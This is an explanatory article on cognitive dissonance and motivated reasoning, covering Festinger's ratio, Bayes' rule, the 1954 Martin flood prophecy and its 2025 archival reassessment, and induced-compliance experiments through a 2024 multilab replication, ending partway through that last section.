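# Cognitive dissonance, reasoning skill and resistance to unwelcome evidence

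## What dissonance theory says about changing one's mind

According to a theory the American psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957, people feel discomfort, known as cognitive dissonance, when they hold conflicting thoughts, and they try to reduce it. They can do this by giving up a belief or by defending it, either by finding more reasons for it or by deciding that the objections are weak. Psychologists have studied these reactions in people who reason well, among others. Skilled reasoners should notice sooner than others that a belief is doubtful, but they may also be better at defending it.

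Suppose a woman takes an evening course on judging evidence. She learns to ask whether a claim rests on a fair comparison, how many people a study included and who dropped out of it. For a few weeks she enjoys finding flaws in advertisements and newspaper columns. Then she considers the herbal tablets she has taken every winter for ten years, and pressed on her whole family, because she believes they prevent colds. Some of her usual arguments for them are of the kind she has just learned to distrust. She could use her new skills either to reject the belief or to defend it.

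### Consonant, dissonant and irrelevant thoughts

Festinger's theory concerns "cognitions", meaning anything a person knows or believes about the world, herself or her own conduct. Two cognitions are irrelevant to each other if neither bears on the other, as with the woman's belief in her tablets and her knowledge of the train timetable. They are consonant if one follows from the other, and dissonant if, considering only those two, the opposite of one follows from the other. "Follows" has a looser meaning here than in logic. *Cognitive Dissonance Theory* (Tueanrat and Alamanos, 2026) includes cultural differences and past experience among the sources of dissonance, alongside logical contradiction. Two thoughts may clash in one setting but not in another.

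Dissonance is stronger when the conflicting thoughts are important. It is also stronger when a thought conflicts with more of what a person knows about the subject.

Thoughts also differ in their resistance to change, and Festinger traced that resistance to two main sources. One is reality, since a person looking at green grass cannot easily think it is another colour. The other is the number of other thoughts a belief fits with, because changing the belief would bring it into conflict with them. The woman's belief in her tablets fits with the advice she gave her sister, the money she spent and her view of herself as sensible about health. Festinger inferred that the dissonance between two thoughts can never exceed the resistance of the less resistant one, because at that point that thought would change.

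People can reduce dissonance in several ways before reaching that point. Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm (2020), in *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction*, summarise Festinger's list as changing one of the conflicting thoughts, adding thoughts that agree with the existing ones, and making the matter seem less important. Festinger's example was a smoker who knows that smoking is harmful. The smoker can quit, decide that smoking is harmless, tell himself that a car accident is the greater danger, or dwell on the pleasures of smoking.

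Psychologists use the term belief disconfirmation when dissonance comes from evidence that a held belief is false. Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues report that people in this position commonly refute or misread the evidence, or turn to others who share the belief, as members of a doomsday group did when the flood they expected in 1954 did not come.

Festinger did not say which of these a given person would choose. He did expect success to depend partly on whether people can find support for the new view and, at least when they have to justify a choice they have already made, partly on mental agility. Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues cite a developmental account in which the complexity of a person's thinking determines the method, so that children simply deny the problem while adults rationalise it. If that is right, a reasoning skill might change the kind of defence people use without changing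 how often they use one.

### The ratio, and a worked example

Writers on the theory usually condense it into a ratio. Choose the belief in question and give every relevant thought a weight for its importance. Let D be the total weight of the thoughts that conflict with the belief and C the total weight of those that agree with it. Then

dissonance = D / (D + C)

The result runs from 0, when everything agrees with the belief, to 1, when nothing does. Some authors divide D by C alone, which ranks cases in the same order.

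Before her course, the woman has two reasons to trust the tablets. She has had few colds since she began taking them (weight 3), and her sister, a nurse, is convinced they work (weight 3). Her one reason to doubt them is a newspaper report she once read about a trial that found no benefit (weight 4). Her dissonance is 4/10, or 0.40, which doesn't bother her much.

The course changes both totals. She sees that a run of healthy winters shows little without a comparison, especially since she started the tablets the year her youngest child left nursery and stopped bringing infections home. Her healthy winters no longer count as a reason, so C falls from 6 to 3. She also looks up the manufacturer's own study and finds that it left out everyone who fell ill and stopped taking the tablets. This flaw, with a weight of 2, raises D from 4 to 6. Dissonance is now 6/9, or 0.67.

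She can reduce the dissonance by using her training to find new support, such as a laboratory result on the plant's active ingredient, a favourable trial from abroad and a plausible account of how the tablets might work. If these have a combined weight of 9, C rises to 12 and dissonance falls to 6/18, or 0.33, lower than before she took the course. Or she can instead use the same training to find fault with the objections. She now notices that the newspaper trial was small and lasted a single winter, and that plenty of studies lose participants. If she cuts the weight of the objections from 6 to 2, dissonance falls to 2/5, or 0.40, the same as before the course.

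She can also give up the belief. The objections are then consistent with her new view, and only her sister's testimony, which has a weight of 3, conflicts with it.

| Her position | Conflicting weight | Agreeing weight | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 4 | 6 | 0.40 |
| After the course | 6 | 3 | 0.67 |
| New supporting reasons added | 6 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Objections played down | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
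| Belief given up | 3 | 6 | 0.33 |

Before the course, giving up the belief would have raised her dissonance ratio from 4/10 to 6/10. Once the ratio for keeping the belief has passed one half, giving it up reduces her dissonance, and in this respect the skill favours changing her mind. But the skill has also made the belief easier to defend, and a vigorous enough defence brings the ratio down to 0.33, the same as giving up the belief would. The ratio alone therefore doesn't predict which she will do. That depends on how resistant the belief is to change, and on many thoughts that the example leaves out, such as the prospect of telling her family that she was wrong for ten years.

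The weights are invented, and nobody has a scale for measuring them in a real person. Vaidis and Bran (2019), in *Respectable Challenges to Respectable Theory*, complain that Festinger used "dissonance" to mean the theory, the conflict between thoughts and the resulting discomfort. Strictly, the ratio describes the conflict. The theory predicts that discomfort grows with the conflict, but Vaidis and Bran find that researchers have seldom examined that link. The experimental record also has weak spots. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance*, describe a large 2024 replication that supported only part of what researchers expected from the theory's most popular laboratory method. The arithmetic is therefore best treated as a way of keeping track of the theory's predictions, not as a measurement of anyone's state of mind.

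### What the evidence warrants

Nothing in the ratio refers to whether the tablets work. For that one needs a separate standard, and the usual one is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. It is easiest to use in terms of odds. Write H for the belief and E for a new piece of evidence:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × [probability of E if H is true / probability of E if H is false]

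The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is twice as likely if the belief is true as if it is false has a ratio of 2 and doubles the odds. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged.

Suppose the woman began the course 80 per cent sure that her tablets worked, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that her healthy winters had contributed a factor of 2 to those odds. She now realises that she would probably have had such winters anyway, so the factor should be 1 and she has to undo the doubling. Her odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. Discovering that an argument for a belief is bad only cancels the support it seemed to give. The gap in the manufacturer's study, however, is a new fact, and it can count against the tablets. If she thinks a maker of useless tablets is twice as likely to publish such a study as a maker of effective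 ones, the likelihood ratio is one half and her odds fall to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent.

Bayes' rule allows her to defend the belief. If the favourable trial from abroad is sound, it should raise her odds, and if the newspaper trial was too small to show much, she is right to discount it. But it matters how she came by these points. If she looked only for favourable reasons, and would have found about as many whether or not the tablets worked, then finding them has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and her odds should stay at about 1 to 1 even as her dissonance drops from 0.67 to 0.33. Similarly, she might not have noticed the newspaper trial's size if it had come out the other way. Examining unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence is called selective scrutiny, and a person can do it without saying anything false.

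### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished two kinds of goal a person may have when considering a question. One is to reach an accurate conclusion, whatever it is. The other, which she called a directional goal, is to reach a particular conclusion. "Motivated reasoning" now usually refers to reasoning with a directional goal.

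In many experiments, people reasoned better when they wanted to be accurate. They relied less on first impressions when experimenters told them they would have to justify their judgments to others, but only if the warning came before they had taken in the information. But Kunda noted that for the wish to be accurate to improve reasoning, a person must also have a better method, recognise it as better and be able to recall it. Without such a method, trying harder may not help, and it can make matters worse if the person's favourite method is a bad one. For someone who wants to be accurate, a course like the woman's should therefore be purely beneficial.

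In Kunda's account, people with directional goals try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they reach the conclusion they want "only to the extent that reason permits." Their goals bias which memories and rules they call up while building the case, and they do not notice this. In one experiment she describes, subjects saw a man answer a set of history questions perfectly. Some expected him to be their partner in a quiz, and others expected to play against him. The future opponents rated his ability lower than the future partners did, attributed more of his success to luck, and expected the average student to do better at the task. But they still rated him above average, because they could not justify a lower rating after his perfect score.

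In much of this research, people who want different conclusions often believed different things to begin with, which could by itself make them read new evidence differently. Kunda tried to avoid this problem by using an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous to women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Heavy and light consumers did not differ in this way among men, who presumably had similar prior beliefs about caffeine but nothing at stake, or among women when the article described the danger as minor. This is decent evidence that the women's wish to reject the claim contributed to their doubt, though it rests on an assumption about what the men believed.

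If people can believe only what they can justify, reasoning skill could either widen or narrow the range of conclusions open to them, since it helps them build arguments but also helps them spot bad ones, including their own. Kunda suspected that careful thought might sometimes increase bias in people who want a particular answer, because thinking more thoroughly turns up more support for it. She noted that nobody had seriously tested this conjecture. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor whose experiments later took up the question, made a similar argument in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* He argued that goals can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists are not exempt.

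Any directional goal can be described as dissonance between two thoughts, such as "I am healthy" and "this research implies that I am not." Kunda thought this description added little, because experiments by 1990 suggested that people changed their attitudes when their view of themselves was threatened, and that inconsistency alone was not enough. If so, the newspaper trial troubles the woman mainly because it makes her look foolish for having recommended the tablets, and she may have more pride at stake after being trained to judge evidence.

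### Three claims about skilled reasoners

Discussions of this subject often confuse three claims that need different evidence. The equal-bias claim is that skilled reasoners favour their own side as much as other people do. The amplification claim is that they favour it more. The training claim is that acquiring a reasoning skill makes a person more resistant to unwelcome evidence than they were before.

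One kind of study can test the equal-bias claim against the amplification claim. Researchers first measure a skill, such as numeracy (the ability and inclination to understand and use numbers) or cognitive reflection (the tendency to check a quick intuitive answer before giving it). They then show people evidence of equal quality, randomly assigning each person evidence that favours either their own side or the opposing one, and compare the reactions. The difference measures myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own position when finding, weighing or producing reasons.

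In an invented example, low scorers accept a sound study 60 per cent of the time when its conclusion suits them and 40 per cent when it does not, a gap of 20 points. If high scorers accept it 80 and 60 per cent of the time, their gap is also 20 points and the equal-bias claim holds, even though they judge sound evidence better on both sides. If their figures are 80 and 45, the gap is 35 points and the amplification claim holds. Figures of 80 and 75 would count against both claims, because greater skill would then go with less bias. The equal-bias claim is harder to establish because a small study can miss a real difference, so supporting it requires samples large enough to rule out any difference that would matter.

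No comparison of this kind can establish the training claim. People who score well on numeracy tests tend to differ from low scorers in other ways, such as schooling or interest in public affairs, and any of these might explain a wider gap. Causation could also run the other way, if years of arguing for a cause improve people's reasoning. Even if learning the skill had made every high scorer less biased than before, high scorers might still show more bias than low scorers.

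To test the training claim, researchers would have to change people's reasoning skill. They could randomly assign volunteers to a course in reasoning or an unrelated course of the same length, and measure, before and after, how each group treats good evidence for and against beliefs its members already hold. They would need to know the quality of the evidence, because rejecting a bad study does not show resistance to good evidence. They should also measure more than whether beliefs change. Vaidis and Bran warn that people can relieve dissonance in many ways, so the absence of one response does not show the absence of discomfort. For example, the woman with the tablets might keep her belief but stop recommending it to anyone and avoid the subject.

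## The failed flood prophecy of 1954 and other refuted believers

The best-known story of people defending a refuted belief concerns Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, and her small group of followers in 1954. Martin believed that beings from other planets sent her messages through automatic writing, moving her hand as she held a pencil. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter learned of the prediction from a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers. Their book, *When Prophecy Fails*, came out in 1956, a year before Festinger's general statement of dissonance theory, and made the group a standard example of people clinging to a disproved belief. In 2025 an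 archival study contradicted most of what the psychologists had reported.

### The prediction and the reported result

Festinger, Riecken and Schachter expected some believers to come out of a refutation more fervent than they went in. They gave five conditions for this in their opening chapter, which Stone's anthology *Expecting Armageddon* (2013) reprints:

1. The believer holds the belief with deep conviction, and it affects how she acts.
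2. She has committed herself to it by doing something important that is hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it beyond doubt.
4. Those events happen, and she recognises that they have.
5. She has the support of other believers.

Conviction and commitment make a belief hard to give up, while a refutation that the believer recognises puts pressure on her to drop it. The authors thought that a believer on her own would probably give way, but that members of a convinced group could support one another in keeping the belief and would start trying to convert outsiders. A believer who knows that the flood did not come cannot dismiss that fact, so the weight against her belief in the dissonance ratio stays high. She can still add weight in its favour by winning converts, because each one gives her another reason to think that she was right.

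Martin's group seemed to meet the conditions. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's student health centre, and his wife Lillian. Charles lost his job that December for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively. Members practised a password for boarding the saucers and removed all the metal from their clothes. On the night itself, several deadlines passed and no saucers appeared. Early on the morning of 21 December, Martin announced a new message, according to which God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

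Until then the group had turned most reporters away. Now its members contacted newspapers to share the "Christmas message", and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve in the hope that the saucers would come late. Martin also pointed to earthquakes elsewhere in the world as evidence that the upheavals had happened. Festinger and his co-authors interpreted the group's new efforts to get publicity as the surge in recruiting they had predicted, and wrote that Martin and the Laugheads came through with their faith "firm, unshaken and lasting".

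A group can become more fervent without any of its members doing so. Callahan (2026), in *The Appeal of the Irrational*, points out that after a prophecy fails, the sceptics leave and the staunchest believers remain. Suppose a group has ten members, five with a conviction of 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 and five with a conviction of 5. The average is 7. If the five less convinced members leave after the failure, the average rises to 9, although nobody's belief has grown stronger. *When Prophecy Fails* describes several such departures, including that of a young woman who went out for a drink with her boyfriend and never returned.

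### What the researchers' own notes record

Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, went through the flying-saucer magazines of the time and a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), he argues that the group recruited before the predicted date and gave up the prophecy soon after it, the reverse of the published story.

The 1956 argument that refutation led the group to recruit requires that it had recruited little beforehand. The researchers described two press releases, a few talks and not much else from that period, but Kelly found much more. In April 1954 Martin was already receiving messages to search for followers and spread the news. The researchers wrote that none of the more than fifty people who received Laughead's first letter about the flood had published it, but a magazine called *Roundhouse* printed it in September and a sequel in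 October. The letter also promised a book of Martin's teachings. According to the observers' notes, Martin clashed with the local police over her work with high-school students and said that her job until the cataclysm was to gather new followers.

Some of Kelly's other evidence is easier to dispute. Riecken noted "a great deal of proselytizing" on 18 December, and the next day's notes describe Martin handing callers over to lieutenants. Both entries predate the failure of the flood prophecy, but the saucers had already failed to appear once when expected, so a defender of the book could count this activity as a response to disappointment. Kelly replies that the authors shifted the line between minimal recruiting and a surge to suit their argument. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining her ideology to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and they counted this as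 minimal recruiting. When she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half on 18 December, they presented it as an example of the surge. The defence also can't account for the April messages and the autumn magazine letters, which came before the saucers first failed to appear.

Kelly also has a simpler explanation for the members' change towards the press. Before the predicted date, they were busy preparing to leave the planet, and the newspapers were mocking them. Afterwards, they had no departure to prepare for and wanted to give their own side. He grants that they kept up the Christmas message for a few days. But Marsh Ray, a paid observer who first visited on Christmas Day, saw no recruiting, only people waiting for a sign and hoping he might be it.

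The prophecy then dropped out of sight. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected the spacemen to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Within two years she was telling an Arizona newspaper that no one could know the hour of a cataclysm. She later taught for decades as Sister Thedra, and her later followers compiled twenty-four volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prediction or the Christmas message. Kelly found no formal recantation by either of the Laugheads, but also no attempt to spread the prophecy, though both had ready audiences for it.

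This is strong evidence that the leading believers stopped promoting the prophecy. It is less clear whether they admitted they had been wrong. Martin said afterwards that she had never expected a physical rescue, but she had sent people running into her back garden to meet the saucers, so she was revising her account of what she had believed. That revision removes the conflict between belief and event about as well as the Christmas message did, and a dissonance theorist could fairly call it dissonance reduction, but it is not increased conviction in the prophecy.

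### Brother Henry

The notes also show that the psychologists helped cause the events they had come to observe. By November the group was treating Riecken as spiritually important. Martin called him Brother Henry, and one of her messages described him as a favourite son of God. Riecken wrote that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had brought it any message.

After the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken pressed the members to admit that the prophecy had failed and mocked Martin's first message trying to explain it. He walked out of the house, and Laughead followed. Indoors, Martin wept, spoke of black beasts and begged the group to stay together. Outside, Riecken told Laughead that he was struggling with his own faith and asked for help. Laughead spoke at length about how much he had given up and how many bridges he had burned. "I can't afford to doubt," he said. Riecken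 thanked him, went back in looking ecstatic, and announced that all his doubts were gone. Festinger recorded that Martin brightened at this and started writing what became the Christmas message.

Laughead's speech sounds like the result of commitment, and he had lost his job before Riecken asked him anything. But he was speaking to a distressed friend whom he took for a spiritual superior and who had just begged for that kind of reassurance. The episode doesn't show what Laughead would have thought if Riecken had not been there, or whether Martin would have produced a better explanation if Riecken had not rejected the first one and then suddenly returned to faith.

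Other observers interfered as well. One of them, Elizabeth Williams, introduced herself to the Laugheads with an invented dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood, and Martin cited the dream as independent confirmation of her own messages. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a news report on Kelly's study, the researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the membership. The other members were ready to find meaning in any stranger. In Discover's account, when high-school pranksters telephoned to say there was a flood in their bathroom, members went to see it.

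One piece of the published evidence for lasting faith looks even worse. The authors described a believer who wanted to take some of his own papers out of a sealed box of prophecies but would not break the seal. By Kelly's reading of the notes, Riecken had posed as an "earthly verifier" for the space beings in order to examine the box, put a magical seal on it himself, and left it with a paid observer.

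Kelly concludes that the authors deliberately misled their readers. The notes do show that they knew about the early recruiting and their own part in the night's events, and that they omitted or played down both. Festinger also changed his account between books. In 1956 he and his colleagues counted 33 people at the meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, where the Laugheads lived, and judged only eight of them heavily committed. In 1957 he wrote that a group of twenty-five to thirty "believed completely". It's harder to show that the three men doubted their main conclusion. They may have thought that Laughead's speech proved it.

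### Damage to the case and damage to the theory

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO belief whom The Debrief interviewed, accepts that the study had ethical problems but thinks Kelly overrates the harm to dissonance theory. He also finds Kelly's focus on recruiting narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief after the prophecy failed. Kelly answers that belief in saucers was common in their circles and did not depend on Martin. Festinger and his co-authors never argued that Christians disappointed by a predicted Second Coming should have given up Christianity, so by their own standard only continued belief in the flood prophecy would count.

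Both men can be right, since they are talking about different beliefs. The date set for the flood had passed, but the belief that beings in space were sending messages was not tied to a date, and Martin had built her life around it. As Festinger's theory predicts, the believers gave up the less resistant belief, the flood prophecy, and kept their belief in the messengers. On this reading, the aftermath is compatible with his general theory but contradicts the special prediction that the refuted belief itself would come back stronger. This compatibility is weak support, though, because the theory allows so many ways of reducing dissonance that almost any aftermath in Oak Park would have fitted it.

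Most of the theory's support comes from laboratory experiments, in many of which people argue against their own opinions, and the material in Festinger's boxes does not affect those results. It does weaken the claim that refutation makes committed believers more convinced and more eager to recruit. *When Prophecy Fails* was the main evidence for that claim, and the remaining evidence has to come from other groups.

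### Other groups whose dates passed

Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published the first follow-up in 1962. They studied an American Pentecostal church whose members went into fallout shelters to await a nuclear attack. Of 135 people who entered, 103 stayed underground for 42 days, until their prophet told them to come out. According to the summary by Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins in *When The Bombs Drop* (1983), the members remained firm in their beliefs and said that God had been testing them and using them to warn an apathetic world. Festinger expected believers who persisted to seek converts too, but these members made no effort to do so, though they had plenty of chances.

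Hardyck and Braden suggested that the 1956 list of conditions was incomplete. They may be right, but adding a new condition whenever a group doesn't behave as expected makes a prediction steadily harder to test.

Balch and colleagues were present, as researchers rarely are, when a prophecy failed. They studied a small sect in Missoula, Montana, that had broken away from the Baha'i faith and was led by a chiropractor named Leland Jensen. He announced that nuclear war would begin at 5.55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 followers in four states planned to take shelter. Many had moved to Missoula to be near him, some from almost 2,000 miles away, and others had run up debts building shelters. Jensen had staked the truth of all his teachings on the date. The researchers judged that the sect met each of the five conditions.

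The researchers waited with the believers in three of the shelters. In the largest, people went on with small jobs as the time approached, and nobody remarked when it passed. Some slipped out through the unfinished door. At about half past eight a group went to a restaurant, where they ate mostly in silence and did not mention the bombs. Jensen soon set a new date, 7 May, which also passed. Conviction and recruiting both fell, and some members took several months to admit to the researchers how badly the failure had shaken them.

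The fall in recruiting is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because members had already cut back in the last weeks before the date to stock their shelters. Even so, the predicted surge did not appear. Balch and colleagues think that social circumstances at the moment of failure matter more than any drive inside the individual. Jensen's followers sat in separate shelters, some of them thirty miles out of town, and had no shared explanation, while Martin's were together in one house, facing reporters who wanted a comment. This account is reasonable, but it was proposed after the event, and Riecken's behaviour in Oak Park is now another possible explanation.

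The two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses that Kelly cites, from 1970 and 1989, both found that failed predictions reduced the group's recruiting. Yet the Witnesses have outlasted several failed dates and would seem to be the movement best suited to the original hypothesis.

### Which groups scholars get to see

Many scholars of new religions abandoned the recruiting hypothesis long ago but kept a milder claim, that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy. J. Gordon Melton argued in 1985 that outsiders focus on the prediction and overlook the rest of what a group believes. If the prediction is only one part of a larger faith, believers can reinterpret it in spiritual terms and carry on. Lorne Dawson, reviewing the field in 1999, warned against relying on Martin's group but agreed that many groups survive.

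Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replies that this literature suffers from survivorship bias, which means judging all cases by those that lasted long enough to be studied. Suppose twenty groups announce a date, fifteen break up within a year and five carry on. A scholar looking ten years later will easily find the five, because they still have an address and a newsletter. If she also finds one of the fifteen in an old press cutting, she will conclude that five groups in six survive, when the true figure is one in four.

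Festinger and his colleagues ran the same risk when they looked for precedents. They described the Anabaptists, a Protestant movement some of whose members expected the world to end in 1533 and sent out missionaries when it didn't. They also described the followers of Sabbatai Zevi, a Jewish mystic who declared himself the Messiah to a few disciples in 1648 and made his claim public after the expected miracles failed to appear. Both movements were big enough to interest historians. The researchers noted that most of the very early Christian predictions had left no usable record of how believers reacted, and said they had picked relatively clear examples of what they were looking for.

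Some of the groups cited as survivors had in fact collapsed. Kelly reports that of five cases Melton used, two groups disintegrated at once, one lost a large part of its members, and the fate of another is impossible to verify. Dawson listed a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source acknowledged that it was already defunct. Both men also counted Martin's group as a survivor. In the published case studies, Kelly finds that the most common outcome is that the group ends, and that groups which base a prediction on the Bible or another widely accepted authority do better than those which rely on a leader's private revelations. That pattern fits Melton's point about the larger faith, because someone who misread the Bible can go on trusting it, whereas a prophet's mistake counts against everything else the prophet has said.

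Two cautions apply to Kelly's figures. First, a group can break up while its members go on believing. *When Prophecy Fails* maintained that this happened to Martin's group, and blamed the breakup on legal trouble and threats to commit her to a mental hospital. Second, small fringe groups tend to be short-lived anyway. Kelly himself quotes a historian who found that some flying-saucer clubs of the period lasted only a few months. Showing that failed prophecies cause groups to break up would require knowing how many similar groups with no prophecy break up in the same time. Kelly's argument does, however, remove the grounds for saying that groups normally survive a failed prophecy.

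### Testing individuals

Field studies follow groups, which people join and leave for many reasons. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson tried to observe the effect in individuals in *Rational Processing or Rationalization?* (1975). Fifty high-school students in a church youth programme first declared publicly whether they believed Jesus was divine, and most said they did. Batson then gave them an article claiming that scholars had shown the New Testament to be a fraud, and told them it was a news report that had been withheld from publication. The students answered questions about their religious beliefs before and after reading the article, and said whether they thought it was true.

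This produced three groups: non-believers, believers who rejected the article, and a smaller number of believers who accepted it. Only the believers who accepted the article expressed stronger belief afterwards than before. Batson concluded that arguing with committed believers has no effect if they reject the facts and may strengthen their belief if they accept them.

The result fits Festinger's fourth condition, since only people who recognise a refutation should feel the conflict. But Batson did not decide who accepted the article, and whatever led some believers to accept it may also have affected their answers to the second questionnaire. A girl who readily believes what an adult in charge hands her, for instance, may also be keen to give the answers a church group expects. Chance could also have produced the result, because answers to questions about faith vary somewhat from one occasion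 to the next. A believer who happened to feel less sure than usual that day would have been readier to accept the article. If her answers then returned to their normal level, her faith would appear to have strengthened even if the article had no effect. Since only a minority of a small sample accepted the article, a few such students could have moved the average.

A better design would randomly give each student one of two versions of the article, one much more convincing than the other, and compare everyone who received the first with everyone who received the second. Random assignment would prevent a student's trust in adults from determining her group. If accepting a refutation strengthens belief, believers given the more convincing version should end up more devout on average. The comparison would need a large sample, because many readers would accept neither version or both.

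David Gal and Derek Rucker did use random assignment in *When in Doubt, Shout!* (2010), but they shook people's confidence rather than refuting their beliefs, and measured how hard those people then tried to persuade others. In one experiment, students wrote down their views on testing consumer products on animals, some with their usual hand and some with the other, because earlier work had found that people feel less sure of thoughts they have written clumsily. Those who had used the other hand put more effort into a message meant to persuade someone else. The effect shrank when participants first had a chance to affirm their values.

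One weakness of that method is that people struggling with the wrong hand may simply have had more left to say. In a second experiment, on people's choice of diet, Gal and Rucker avoided this problem by asking some participants to recall times when they had felt uncertain and others to recall times when they had felt certain. Recalling uncertainty again led to more advocacy, particularly among people to whom the belief was important. In a third experiment, on the choice between Apple and Windows computers, the effect depended on the listener, with doubt making people keener to persuade someone they thought was open-minded.

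Each experiment had roughly a hundred participants, divided among several conditions. Samples of that size give unstable estimates, so larger studies need to confirm the finding. Gal and Rucker found that people argued more when they felt less sure. If the result holds up, energetic advocacy is poor evidence of strong conviction. Festinger and his colleagues took the calls to the newspapers as a sign that Martin's followers believed more firmly than ever, but in that case the same calls could have come from people who were starting to doubt.

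### How often refuted believers harden

There is little evidence that people generally become more convinced when their beliefs are refuted. The 1956 account reports an increase in conviction but is no longer trustworthy, and Batson's study found an increase among the few students who chose to accept the article. Jensen's followers met all five conditions and became less convinced. Hardyck and Braden's church members stayed firm and clearly defended their belief against the evidence with a story about a test of faith, but staying firm is not the same as becoming more certain. More commonly, at least among people who stay involved, believers quietly abandon the part that events have refuted and keep the larger belief it came from. The woman with the herbal tablets would be doing this if she stopped claiming that they prevent colds and said instead that they support her general health.

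None of these researchers measured reasoning skill, so their results cannot show whether skilled reasoners defend a refuted belief more often than others do. Charles Laughead, who had medical training, said that he couldn't afford to doubt, but his case is weak evidence about skilled reasoners. He was only one man, he had already lost his job over the prophecy, and the psychologist who asked him to keep the faith needed him to do so.

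## Writing against one's own opinion

In the laboratory, dissonance researchers have relied mainly on a method called induced compliance. An experimenter gets people to say or write something they disagree with, then measures whether their opinion has moved towards it. In these experiments a belief conflicts with the person's own behaviour, whereas for Dorothy Martin's followers it conflicted with an event.

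### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had male students at Stanford do an hour of deliberately tedious work. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with twelve spools and emptying it, and another half-hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told the student, falsely, that some participants heard the tasks praised before they began. He said the assistant who usually praised them had not turned up, and offered to hire the student to do it instead. He paid some students one dollar and others twenty dollars (over 200 dollars today).

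The next participant, a young woman who was in on the plan, mentioned that a friend had found the experiment boring. Most of the men assured her that it was very interesting. A control group did the tasks but never had to praise them. Afterwards an interviewer, who did not know which group each student was in, asked them to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

Festinger and Carlsmith used the dissonance ratio to predict that a smaller payment would change a person's opinion more than a larger one. The student's thought "I told her it was fun" conflicts with his memory of a dull hour. It agrees with the payment and the experimenter's need for help, which are reasons for having said it. With invented weights of 4 for the memory, 2 for the request and 1 for a single dollar, dissonance is 4/(4 + 2 + 1), or 0.57. If twenty dollars has a weight of 6, dissonance falls to 4/(4 +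 2 + 6), or 0.33. The student paid one dollar therefore has more dissonance to get rid of, and he can do it by deciding that the tasks weren't so bad.

The control group rated the tasks −0.45 on average, the twenty-dollar group −0.05 and the one-dollar group +1.35. Chance would rarely produce gaps as large as those between the one-dollar group and the other two. The groups' answers hardly differed when the interviewer asked how much they had learned, a question the researchers had included because it had nothing to do with the lie.

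Excluding participants may have biased the experiment's result, a weakness that recurs in later work. Festinger and Carlsmith began with 71 students and discarded 11, leaving 20 in each group. Seven of the 11 came from the one-dollar group, including two who told the woman the truth and one who demanded her phone number so that he could explain later. There was a good reason to drop them, since students who hadn't lied had nothing to justify. But they may have been the students who found the tasks dullest, and losing them would have raised the one-dollar group's average.

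### From payment to choice

Researchers later replaced the payment with a choice. Buttlar and colleagues trace the change to Jack Brehm, Arthur Cohen and Joel Cooper, who came to regard free choice as necessary for the effect. In the usual version, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they may refuse (high choice) and tells the others to write (low choice). A student told to write can blame the experimenter, just as the student paid twenty dollars could give the money as a reason. A student who agreed freely has no such excuse, so she should feel more dissonance and become more favourable to the fees.

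Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper published a much-cited experiment of this kind in 1983. They recruited thirty students who opposed a campus alcohol ban. Ten freely wrote in favour of the ban, ten wrote in favour of it with little choice, and ten freely wrote against it. The students who had freely argued for the ban moved towards it much more than the others did.

Psychologists express such a difference as d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. A common estimate of the average d in social psychology is about 0.4. In Croyle and Cooper's experiment d was 2.40, which would mean that about 99 in 100 of the high-choice students changed more than the average student in the comparison groups. Effects this large are rare in psychology, and with ten people per group the estimate could easily be far too high.

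Groups of this size were normal. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) collected 104 earlier experiments that used essays and varied how much choice participants had, and found a median of 13.5 people per condition. None of the researchers had preregistered their analysis, meaning publicly fixed it before seeing the data. With groups that small, a difference is significant on the usual test only if d is at least about 0.8. If the true effect were 0.4, every experiment that detected it would report an effect roughly twice that size or larger, and the experiments that missed it might never be published. A long series of large published effects is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

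### Thirty-nine laboratories

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the 1983 experiment on a much larger scale, recruiting 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They chose it partly because Croyle and Cooper had measured attitudes both before and after the essay, which many dissonance researchers had not done. The journal approved the design and the main analyses before data collection began.

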